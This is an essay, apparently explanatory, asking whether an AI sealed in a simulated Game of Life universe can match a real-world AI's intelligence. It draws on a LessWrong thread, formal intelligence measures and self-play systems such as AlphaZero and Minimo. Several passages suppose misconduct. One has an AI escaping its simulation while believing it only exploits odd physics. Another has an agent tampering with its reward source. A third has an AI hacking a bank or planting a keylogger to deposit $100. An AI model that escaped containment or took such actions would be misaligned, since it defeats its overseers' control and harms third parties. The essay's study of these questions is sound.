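# Whether an AI confined to a simulated universe can be as intelligent as one in the real world

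## The dispute and the kind of AI it concerns

An AI is confined to a simulated universe when everything it observes and does happens inside a running program, which supplies that universe's rules, its starting state and everything else in it. The dispute is about whether such an AI can be as intelligent as one that deals with the real world, meaning as able to learn, work things out and get things done. Whether anyone could keep a powerful AI from getting out of the simulation is a separate, better-known question.

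The capability question came up in March 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in a thread called *The Friendly AI Game*. On the forum, a "Friendly" AI is an advanced AI whose actions turn out well for humanity. Players proposed a goal for such an AI, stated as exactly as they could, and others explained how a superhuman machine with that goal would do something hideous. The thread's creator thought it unlikely that any proposal would survive, and hoped the exercise might persuade people that the problem was hard. An unusual entry, from a contributor who writes as cousin_it, proposed an AI whose goals would involve nothing in our world, because its starting assumptions would rule out our world's existence.

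### cousin_it's design

The proposal was three sentences long. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Build a small artificial world and start the AI inside it.
2. Give the AI a prior on which that world is the only one that exists.
3. Give it a utility function that rewards writing the answer to a formally specified question in a set place in that world.
4. Run the program for many cycles, stop it, and read what the AI has written.

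cousin_it's example of a suitable world was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every tick a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Those rules are the entire physics. They are still rich enough for someone to build, out of patterns of live cells, a computer that can run any program, and so in principle an AI. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, suggested what the word would mean there: a self-modifying structure that contains a representation of the board around it and plans with that representation to reach its goals.

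A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. The first objection to the proposal concerned the AI's prior. The objector wrote that an AI sure of living in the only universe would treat everything it observed as part of that universe. It might break out while thinking it had merely found an odd feature of Game of Life physics, much as people exploit quantum mechanics without supposing that they have left the universe. cousin_it answered that this objection fits a different prior, on which whatever universe the AI observes is all there is, and admitted having no idea how to write that prior down. The prior in the proposal specifies a particular mathematical structure, these cells under these rules, and gives hidden properties zero probability. Another commenter, Vladimir_M, asked how to stop the AI from forming theories that include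 something like our world, given that physicists form theories about things they can't observe. cousin_it didn't see why the AI would form theories at all. The AI could start in a universe empty except for its own machinery, with a prior that already contained the complete initial state.

A utility function scores outcomes and so defines what an agent tries to bring about. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. According to a footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, such an agent aims only at the reward and may tamper with whatever delivers it, whereas a utility function attaches value to states of affairs. In cousin_it's world, the utility function scores patterns of cells, and a correct answer in the right place scores well. A human reads the answer only after the run is over, so the AI never gets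 a reply.

An AI that knows all the rules and the whole starting state of its universe might seem to have nothing left to find out. cousin_it had already described a small version of this situation in a 2010 post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent is a short program that returns a number standing for an action. The world is another program, which calls the agent and returns the resulting utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, then the world returns U", and then returns the A with the largest U it has found. In the post's example, the agent proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

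Nothing in that setup is uncertain, and the agent's only work is deduction. The scheme is a thought experiment, and cousin_it agreed that it was completely impractical when a commenter pointed out that going through every proof would be too slow even for the toy example. But it describes an agent that chooses its actions by proving theorems, which is close to the charge that cousin_it's main critic would make in 2011.

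### Sotala's three tasks and Wei Dai's question

The critic was Kaj Sotala, another regular contributor. He wrote in *The Friendly AI Game* that an AI that only answers formally specified questions and knows nothing of an external world sounds much more like a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs of formally stated claims, than like the general AI that people hope to build. He asked what use it would be for the jobs they want done. cousin_it replied that such an AI can be "just as intelligent as one living in the real world". cousin_it added that you couldn't ask it directly to feed children in Africa but would have many other options, and pointed to an earlier discussion of what people could get from a machine that answers only precise questions.

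Sotala granted that it could be a very good theorem prover. Then he listed three requests that it could not meet:

- Say what the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humanity is like. CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more the people it wished to be.
- Say what the best way is for him to make a lot of money.
- Translate a book from English into Finnish so that a native speaker considers it a good translation.

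He gave the same reason for all three, which was that the AI has no access to information about the world. He concluded that cousin_it's AI is narrow, although it could be broad if somebody gave it more information.

All three tasks require more information, but that need is much easier to meet for Finnish than for CEV. Finnish speakers have written a great deal down, so libraries already hold most of what a translator has to know. Good ways to make money depend on who is asking, and on prices and competitors that change from week to week. CEV depends on what goes on in people's heads and on what would go on there under conditions that have never existed. The commenter TheOtherDave remarked elsewhere in the thread that working it out would take an enormous amount of data that nobody has at present.

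Wei Dai, whose ideas on decision theory lay behind cousin_it's 2010 post, asked why, if the questions really were mathematical, anyone would put an AI in a simulated universe and risk creating something bad inside it, when they could run a relatively simple theorem prover that surely has no consciousness. Cousin_it had wanted to ask for a fast algorithm for SAT (the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true) and for short proofs of mathematical theorems. Dai wondered whether the idea was that having a body and surroundings helps with mathematics. He allowed that practice with uncertainty about facts might plausibly help an AI handle uncertainty about mathematics, but objected that an AI with cousin_it's prior has no uncertainty about facts to practise on.

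cousin_it answered that an AI in a simulated universe can improve itself, which would make it more powerful than the theorem provers of the day. So can a theorem prover, Wei Dai replied: it can write a provably better prover and hand control to it. cousin_it then fell back on clarity. A simulated universe gives a precise meaning to "action" and "utility function", because the AI can have a full description of itself within that world and a scoring rule over the states of the same world, and this seemed more elegant than a program whose only move is to output its own successor. The two of them left it there, and who was right depends on how far proving theorems can take an AI that has no outside facts.

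### Sealed, supplied, connected

Sotala's remark about giving the AI more information shifts the argument from cousin_it's AI, which receives no information about our world, to the broad AI Sotala had in mind, which receives plenty. An AI that made the money itself, instead of advising him on how to make it, would also have to act in the world. Commenters in the thread move between these cases without noting the change, so it helps to name them.

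An AI is *fully sealed* if it lives in a simulated universe and nobody gives it any data about the real one. cousin_it's design is fully sealed. Programmers come close to this with self-play, in which a system learns by competing with copies of itself or setting problems for them. A program can learn a board game this way from the rules and its own matches, without any record of how people play.

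Perfect sealing is an idealisation. A commenter called Johnicholas imagined a cosmic ray striking the computer and breaking a rule of the Game of Life where the AI could see it. The AI tries to explain the violation, using its own peculiar utility function as a further clue, and concludes that the Game of Life must be much bigger than it had thought, with most of its area simulating another universe. In fact the other universe is simulating the Game of Life, but the AI has still worked out that another universe exists. cousin_it replied that unreliable hardware is a problem for every AI. Another commenter, Alexandros, replied that the computer could calculate each cell at least twice and halt if the results disagreed. Checking the cells would not remove the clue in the utility function, because the AI's questions come from outside the simulation. A request for proofs of theorems that human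 mathematicians care about carries a little information about those mathematicians, though far less than a Finnish translator needs.

An AI is *supplied with data* if it is still confined to a simulated universe but can consult records of the real world. It can't act on the real world or ask for a record that its makers left out. Wei Dai's own entry in the game, the "Philosophical Insight Generator", is roughly of this kind, though it has no simulated universe. The program would use a model of a volunteer's mind to generate strings of fewer than 200 characters and would print the 100,000 that the model rated most insightful. The volunteer and the rest of the research team would read and discuss them, update the model and run the program again. The people decide which new facts the program receives between runs. A language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next piece of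 text from a vast body of mostly human writing, is in a similar position while it trains on that text. This changes once people start talking to it, and changes further when they let it browse the web or run software for them.

A *connected* AI observes the real world and acts on it. The clearest example in *The Friendly AI Game* came from Dorikka, who suggested giving an AI the easy goal of depositing 100 dollars in a particular bank account and having it shut down afterwards. Dorikka argued that the AI could hack a bank or steal card details with a keylogger, and that methods this easy would leave it no need for anything drastic. Johnicholas, who said he was only trying to write amusing science fiction, suggested that it could take out a loan at ridiculous interest, or sign contracts to dispose of toxic waste and leave its owner to fulfil them. All of these schemes require knowledge of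 banks, passwords, courts or contracts, and a sealed AI in the Game of Life would have no reason to suspect that any of those things exist.

All three definitions use the usual model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later LessWrong post, calls this the "cartesian cybernetic framework" and objects that nothing in physics marks a sharp boundary between agent and environment. The objection also applies to cousin_it's AI, which would itself be a pattern of cells among other cells. But it matters little here, because a sealed AI differs from a supplied or connected one in where its information comes from and how far its actions reach, and those differences remain even if the agent's boundary is unclear.

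### Two meanings of "as intelligent"

The claim itself is ambiguous. "As intelligent" may mean equally able to learn and reason, or equally successful at real tasks. Suppose two copies of one program run on identical computers. One copy runs in a Game of Life world, and the other has a library of Finnish novels, dictionaries, and English books with their published translations. If someone asks both for a Finnish version of a new book, only the copy with the library has any chance of producing something a Finn would want to read, even though both started with the same ability to learn and reason.

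cousin_it's sentence is easiest to defend as a claim about ability, and Sotala's three tasks are tests of success. Each man's position also gives the other something. cousin_it admitted that nobody could ask the AI directly to feed anyone. Sotala said that more information could make it broad, which would be false if the program lacked the ability to use what it got. (cousin_it's prior makes trouble for this last point, since an AI with no doubts about its own world may have no way to take in facts about another.)

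cousin_it and Sotala also disagreed about which tasks such an AI could do, and no definition of intelligence will settle that. cousin_it thought that people could get much of what they want from an AI by stating it as precise questions, while Sotala listed things he thought nobody could get that way from an AI without information about the world. The claim about ability also rests on the assumption that an AI which had only ever dealt with cells on a grid would become as good at learning new things as one that had dealt with people, markets and languages. Neither of them offered any evidence about that in their exchange.

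## What it means for one AI to be as intelligent as another

Checking cousin_it's claim requires a way to compare the intelligence of two agents, and researchers have proposed several that give different answers. A variation on the earlier example shows where they differ. Two copies of one program run on identical computers. One is still sealed in a Game of Life world, but the other now has internet access, a bank account and people in Finland to write to. Both start with the same broad prior, which gives some probability to a vast range of possible worlds. cousin_it's AI, whose prior covers only one world, is a separate case.

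### Universal intelligence

A mathematical definition suits cousin_it best. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to measure the intelligence of any machine, whatever its senses, body or surroundings. They distilled experts' informal definitions into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

They make this exact with the usual exchange of actions and observations, in which the environment also sends a reward in each cycle. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result and earns a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

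The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, described purely by its behaviour. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, earned and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, described in the same way. It gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
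- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and which never pay more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some agreed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

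The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, which follows from the formula 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but it is more complicated, so 58 would not be considered the intelligent answer.

A system that specializes in one environment scores badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess is only one term in the sum and has a small weight. In other environments, Deep Blue fails to detect even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This kind of specialization is close to what Sotala meant by "narrow".

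The formula doesn't refer to where the agent is running. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent would earn if someone put it in μ, and the sum covers the same environments for every agent. The sealed copy and the connected copy follow the same rule π, so they have the same score, and cousin_it is right by this definition.

Legg and Hutter deliberately separate intelligence from success. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, given the evidence available. A sealed AI that can't produce a Finnish novel may likewise be doing as well as anything could in its position.

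The tie becomes less exact once the copies have run for years. The connected copy has now learned Finnish, and if its memory counts as part of the agent, the two policies differ. But Finnish raises the score only in environments where it is useful, and those probably take a long program to describe. The Game of Life has very short rules, so what the sealed copy has learned about cells may well raise its score more than Finnish raises the connected copy's.

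Critics have objected to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a more damaging result, that changing the reference machine can overturn the whole ranking. The change had seemed harmless because it alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum.

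The definition is also hard to turn into a real test because no program can calculate K exactly, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The choice of weights matters a lot when ranking a chess program against a person, but the two copies get the same score under any weights because they have the same policy.

### Efficiency at gaining skill

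Leike and Hutter also point out that a program could do well on a universal intelligence test by storing a perfect player's early moves in a table. Many people would hesitate to call that program intelligent. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this hesitation.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can buy it, with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must once have learned chess, and is therefore good at learning. A chess program may have learned nothing, in which case the intelligence on display belongs to its programmers. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it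 is to generalise from that practice to the test. (Chollet calls the built-in knowledge "priors", which is a looser use of the word than cousin_it's.)

The formal model behind this has two phases. In training, the task produces a situation and the system writes a program to handle it. The task then scores the program's response and returns feedback, and the system updates itself before the next situation arrives. In evaluation, the last program runs unchanged on new situations, without help from the system that wrote it. Skill is measured by how well the program does, and intelligence by how much skill the system gained from a given amount of knowledge and practice.

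So it would be unfair to compare the copies by asking each for a Finnish novel today. A fairer test would give both the same Finnish lessons and then compare how well they translate. Two fresh copies would do equally well because they are the same program with the same training, which again supports cousin_it's view. The sealed copy can be as intelligent as its twin while it is sealed, but nobody can show this with Finnish without giving it lessons, which would end its isolation.

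Copies are harder to compare after years of different experience. Chollet wants testers to correct for knowledge about the world, such as what objects are like, but not for assumptions that guide learning, such as the expectation that events have causes. Those assumptions are part of what he is trying to measure. If dealing with people and markets has made the connected copy a faster learner, it is now the more intelligent of the two. Only experiments can show whether experience would transfer to other learning in this way.

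Chollet also thinks that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range anyone can meaningfully assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. (They themselves wondered whether a human, whose brain is largely set up for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.) His proposed test of human-like intelligence assumes only a few things that infants seem to know from birth:

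- Objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A system without these assumptions starts at a disadvantage. A Game of Life world that is empty apart from the AI's own machinery has plenty of geometry, but no other agents and almost nothing like a solid object. If the programmers left these assumptions out, the sealed copy would have little chance to learn them. It might prove theorems just as well but do much worse at the jobs people do, so on Chollet's account "just as intelligent" is incomplete unless we specify the tasks.

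Not everyone accepts that intelligence comes down to efficiency at learning. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's definition, allows that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the habit of ranking all intelligent beings along one line. It describes an alternative view, on which an AI can fail at a seemingly obvious task and still have outstanding general intelligence, and can excel at one type of task without being good at many others. On this view, the copy sealed in the simulation could be highly intelligent even if its Finnish were bad, and its skill at proving theorems wouldn't be enough to show that its abilities were broad.

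### Intelligence as part of a situation

In 2017 Chollet had taken a line much less friendly to cousin_it. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* attacked the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could design better AIs, which would design better ones still, and leave humanity far behind. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.)

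Chollet objected to the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could grow without limit whatever its situation. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, since it comes with expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. He added that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that greater intelligence can only come from a mind, its body and its environment developing together.

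cousin_it's AI is about as close to a brain in a jar as anyone could design. On this view the sealed copy might become very good at being a pattern of cells on a grid, and the connected copy at dealing with our world, but there is no neutral standpoint from which they are equally intelligent. Sotala's three tasks all belong to our world, so this account favours him.

Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical voice in the field who thought problem-solving could go on independently of an environment. His point was that some methods work in many more environments than others, and he illustrated it with ways of predicting a coin:

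- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and can't adapt to any other.
- Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50% and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). A couple of hundred tosses are enough for it to get close to the bias of most coins.
- A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and stay there.
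- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no ordinary computer can carry out, considers every computable pattern and favours those with short programs. It can learn any sequence that a short program generates.

If the coin is in fact fair, none of these methods needs to do much worse than guessing. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In our world, the past is a guide. Humans can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because induction from past experience still works there.

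This seems a good answer to the theorem. The Game of Life and our own universe both have regular laws, and one method could be general enough to handle both. Yudkowsky's answer about children also helps cousin_it's case. The human visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but evolution could rely on light being present. Yudkowsky suggested that if children had often grown up in darkness, the retina might have evolved to send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. So a mind might develop properly on artificial input.

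But in the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also concedes a point that matters to Sotala, which is that getting from a broad prior to a specific problem takes some experience. He denies only that it must take a lot, and asks what would be so bad about an AI taking three days to learn to use an octopus's body. The sealed copy doesn't get even three days, because it has no experience of our world.

### What cousin_it's prior costs

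In the comparison so far, both copies have a broad prior. The proposal in *The Friendly AI Game* instead excludes universal priors ("no universal priors plz") and assigns probability 1 to a single world.

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise its confidence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the agent's confidence in H before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true. If an agent starts with a confidence of 0.999999 and then sees something a billion times likelier if H is false, its confidence falls to about 0.001. But if P(H) is exactly 1, then P(not H) is 0, and the second term in the brackets is 0 however strong the evidence is. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the agent's confidence stays at 1. The only exception is evidence that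 H rules out completely. In that case P(E | H) is also 0, and the rule gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The exception matters here because the starting state and rules of the Game of Life fix every later cell. Suppose the makers write a Finnish dictionary onto the grid. If the dictionary was part of the starting state, the AI already knew about that arrangement of cells, so seeing it doesn't change the AI's beliefs. If the dictionary appears later, in cells that should be dead under the rules, Bayes' rule is undefined, and the AI does whatever its programmers wrote for that case. Either way, Bayes' rule can't lead the AI to believe in Finland. The AI in Johnicholas's story, which worked out from a cosmic ray that another universe existed, must have had a different prior.

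cousin_it's AI could still prove theorems, and could study the dictionary as a puzzle about symbols. But it has no way to treat the dictionary as being about our world, so Sotala was too generous when he said that more information could make it broad.

This agent therefore has low universal intelligence. The formula covers every computable environment, and the agent would enter each one certain that it was in the Game of Life. In the two-coin game, it would meet observations to which its prior assigns zero probability, and Bayes' rule could never lead it to favour one head. Like Deep Blue, it would be good in one environment and nearly helpless elsewhere. Its score would also suffer because Legg and Hutter count reward, which the agent would receive only where the arrangements of cells it wants happened to bring it.

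A prior can do great damage even when it rules nothing out. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an ideal and uncomputable agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated over all computable environments. When AIXI's prior matches the weights in the formula, it has the highest possible universal intelligence. They then give it what they call a dogmatic prior, built as follows:

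1. Choose any computable policy, however foolish.
2. Define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, and pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it.
3. Give that environment about 99% of the prior probability, and spread the remaining 1% over all computable environments.

Total reward lies between 0 and 1, so the agent expects less than 0.01 from any departure from the foolish policy. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience doesn't correct it, because while it follows the policy, the punishing environment predicts the same observations as the normal mixture and so never loses probability. If the policy gets every third prediction right in a guessing game with two possible answers, AIXI will keep earning a third of the reward when random guessing would earn half. Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable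 dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's universal intelligence as close as you like to the minimum.

cousin_it's prior falls outside these theorems, which assume that every computable environment has some probability, but it is worse in one way. The dogmatic agent still learns to predict what it sees while it obeys, and a single accidental departure could show it that the punishment was imaginary. cousin_it's agent can't learn even that much about another world. On Legg and Hutter's definition, then, cousin_it was right that living in a simulated universe needn't make an AI less intelligent, and Sotala was right that this particular AI would be narrow.

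The simulated universe doesn't require the narrow prior. In the comments on *The Friendly AI Game*, Alexandros, who had suggested calculating each cell twice, asked whether the single-universe prior was necessary, since the simulation could sit inside a larger simulated "moat" universe and everything would shut down if anything leaked into the moat. An AI in that arrangement could have the same broad prior as its connected twin, and the same universal intelligence. It could also come to suspect a world outside its own, which the narrow prior would have prevented.

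## Theorem proving: what reasoning yields without outside facts

Sotala conceded from the start that cousin_it's AI could be a very good theorem prover. A theorem follows from stated axioms by stated rules, so an AI that has both needs no other facts to prove it. For example, finding out whether 2,147,483,647 is prime requires computation but no observation of the world. A computer in a sealed room and one on the internet will both find that it is prime if they run the same program.

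In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and can be listed by a program, some claims can be neither proved nor disproved from it. This limit applies equally to a confined AI and a connected AI that use the same axioms.

### Proof by enumeration

A toy system shows what the computation involves. Its only axiom is the number 1, and it has two rules: from any number you may go to its double, or to the number plus 3. A number is a theorem if some chain of these steps leads to it from 1. To find out whether 10 is a theorem, a program can try everything:

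1. One step from 1 gives 2 and 4.
2. Two steps give 4, 5, 7 and 8.
3. Three steps give 7, 8, 10, 11, 14 and 16.

In a toy proof system that starts from 1 and allows only doubling or adding 3, one proof of 10 is to double 1, add 3 and double again. Trying every chain of steps takes no skill, but the number of chains doubles with each added step. There are 8 chains of three steps, about a million of twenty and about a trillion of forty. Practical proof systems usually offer many more choices. With 30 options at each point, a ten-step proof is one of about 590 trillion chains. A prover that could reliably pick the three most promising options each time would have only 59,049 chains to try. Most of the skill in this kind of theorem proving therefore lies in guessing which steps are worth trying.

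Sometimes a better idea makes the search unnecessary. Suppose the question is whether 3,000,000 is a theorem. Both rules make numbers larger, so a program could list all two million theorems up to 3,000,000, find that the target isn't among them, and stop. (Richer systems often have no such stopping point, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist can run forever.) But the starting number, 1, isn't a multiple of 3, and neither doubling nor adding 3 ever turns a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is. The rules already implied this, but once someone discovers it, they can conclude without a search that neither 3,000,000 nor any other multiple of 3 is a theorem.

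### How a system can learn from rules it already has

It may seem odd to call this learning. AlphaZero, a program the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method are short, yet the trained program contains megabytes of learned numbers, and it is not obvious where that information came from.

The usual mathematics of information makes the question harder. Let K(x) be the complexity of some data x, measured by its shortest program as in Legg and Hutter's formula. If a program f turns x into new data f(x), then

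K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a fixed constant. Put the rules of chess in place of x and the training method in place of f, and the trained player contains hardly more information than those two short descriptions. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reject that conclusion and blame an assumption behind the formula, which is that whoever uses the information has unlimited computing power. Someone with unlimited power could work out perfect chess from the rules in an instant, so a description of perfect chess would be no news. Everyone else is in a different position. The product of two large primes determines both primes, for example, but recovering them from it takes far more work than multiplying them did.

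Their alternative starts from a learner that can spend only a limited time T. Among all the programs that run within that time and assign probabilities to the possible data X, pick the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

- |P| is the length of the program in bits. For the winning program, Finzi and colleagues call this length the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures how much structure the learner can find.
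- E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data after using the program's predictions. It measures how much of the data looks random to the learner.

They tested this on worlds simpler than the Game of Life. Each world is a single row of live or dead cells, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 ticks after a random start. Rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short to write down, but the results differed. Under rule 15 the row behaves periodically, and the model soon predicted it as well as possible, with little to learn along the way. Under rule 30 the model made no progress, because the result looked like noise. Under rule 54 the model kept improving with more computation and learned much more structure than under the other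 two.

The Game of Life is a natural example of this. With enough computing power, an AI could predict the grid by applying the rules tick by tick. With less, it does better to learn about objects such as stationary blocks and "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that this meets their formal definition, but they found the effect under rule 54. Models that had to predict the final row directly learned more about the rule's moving patterns as their computing budget grew. Models that could write out the intermediate rows did worse at small budgets. Past a certain budget, they apparently learned the short method of applying the rule repeatedly, and their epiplexity dropped abruptly.

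A limited learner can therefore use more concepts than an unlimited one. Even an AI that knows the rules and starting state of its universe still has plenty to find out, because it can't compute all the consequences. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, which may be useless for other tasks. And no amount of processing can add information about things outside the data.

### Three board games from the rules alone

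In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores possible continuations, focusing mostly on those that the network rates highly.

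Training starts with random settings and repeats a simple cycle:

1. The program plays both sides of a game, using the search to choose each move.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. The program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the real result.

The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses, and the network learns from those choices. The improved network then makes the next search better. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. Those four hours included a great deal of practice, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the 2017 shogi champion, it won 90, drew 2 and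 lost 8.

AlphaZero did this with much less search than its opponents. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it must have been choosing much better positions to examine. It also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings and played each of them often during training. Centuries of human play and a few hours of self-play led to some of the same ideas, presumably because those ideas follow from the rules.

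People had written the rules Stockfish used to evaluate chess positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could find rules of thumb good enough for a strong Go program, so programs had to learn, at first from records of human games and later from self-play, which replaced the human data.

Humans therefore gave AlphaZero only the rules, a way of representing the board, the learning method and the hardware. Its success is good evidence that a sealed system can become superhuman at something. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and all three games start from a fixed position and end with a clear result. Mathematics has no fixed starting position, and somebody has to decide what to prove.

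### Mathematics from the axioms

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called Minimo that makes that decision for itself. It is the closest of these experiments to a fully sealed mathematician. Minimo uses a language model, but the model starts with random settings and has never seen any human text. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. A filter allows only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model writes grammatical mathematics, although much of it is false.
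2. The model guides a search for a proof of each conjecture.
3. The system collects the successful proofs, along with anything else it happened to prove on the way. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 has to fail, but it may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and the system then treats the search as a successful attempt at that.
4. The model trains on these proofs and on how difficult each one was, and then aims for harder conjectures that it can still prove.

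The experimenters ran five rounds in each of three areas: propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory, which studies operations that can be combined and undone. The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures got longer:

| Area | Average proof at first | Average proof later | Longest proof at first | Longest proof later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 steps | 4.21 steps | 5 steps | 11 steps |
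| Arithmetic | 2.36 steps | 3.35 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
| Group theory | 2.67 steps | 5 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |

Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on problems that people had chosen, because longer proofs could just mean that it had become good at its own strange puzzles. They used 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. Minimo's success rate on both sets rose as it trained, although it had never practised on these problems. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers n and m, which requires induction on the right variable.

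These are very small achievements by human standards. The experimenters also picked test problems that Minimo could reasonably prove straight from the axioms, because it could not store a theorem and reuse it later as a lemma. A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Without lemmas, Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them more cluttered. Its hardest late conjecture in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the operation that changes nothing, so both sides of the conclusion are obviously e.

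How much this counts against a sealed AI is unclear. Minimo had very little practice, only five rounds of 200 conjectures in each area, and its library was fixed by design. A larger system that could add to its library might do far better, but it would also need a way to judge which results and definitions were worth keeping, a problem Poesia and colleagues leave for future work. They mention one much stronger system that learned from axioms, AlphaGeometry, which trained on hundreds of millions of artificial problems and was very good at olympiad geometry. But its makers had given it a solver designed for geometry.

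### Provers that start from human writing

The title *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests something even closer to a sealed AI. The system makes up its own programming exercises, and a computer running Python checks the answers. Some exercises give a program and an input and ask for the output. Others give a program and an output and ask for an input that would produce it. A third kind gives examples of inputs and outputs and asks for the program.

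One language model both sets the exercises and solves them. It gets no reward for setting an exercise that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so an exercise it solves one time in eight earns 0.875. This trains the model to set exercises at the edge of its ability. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input.

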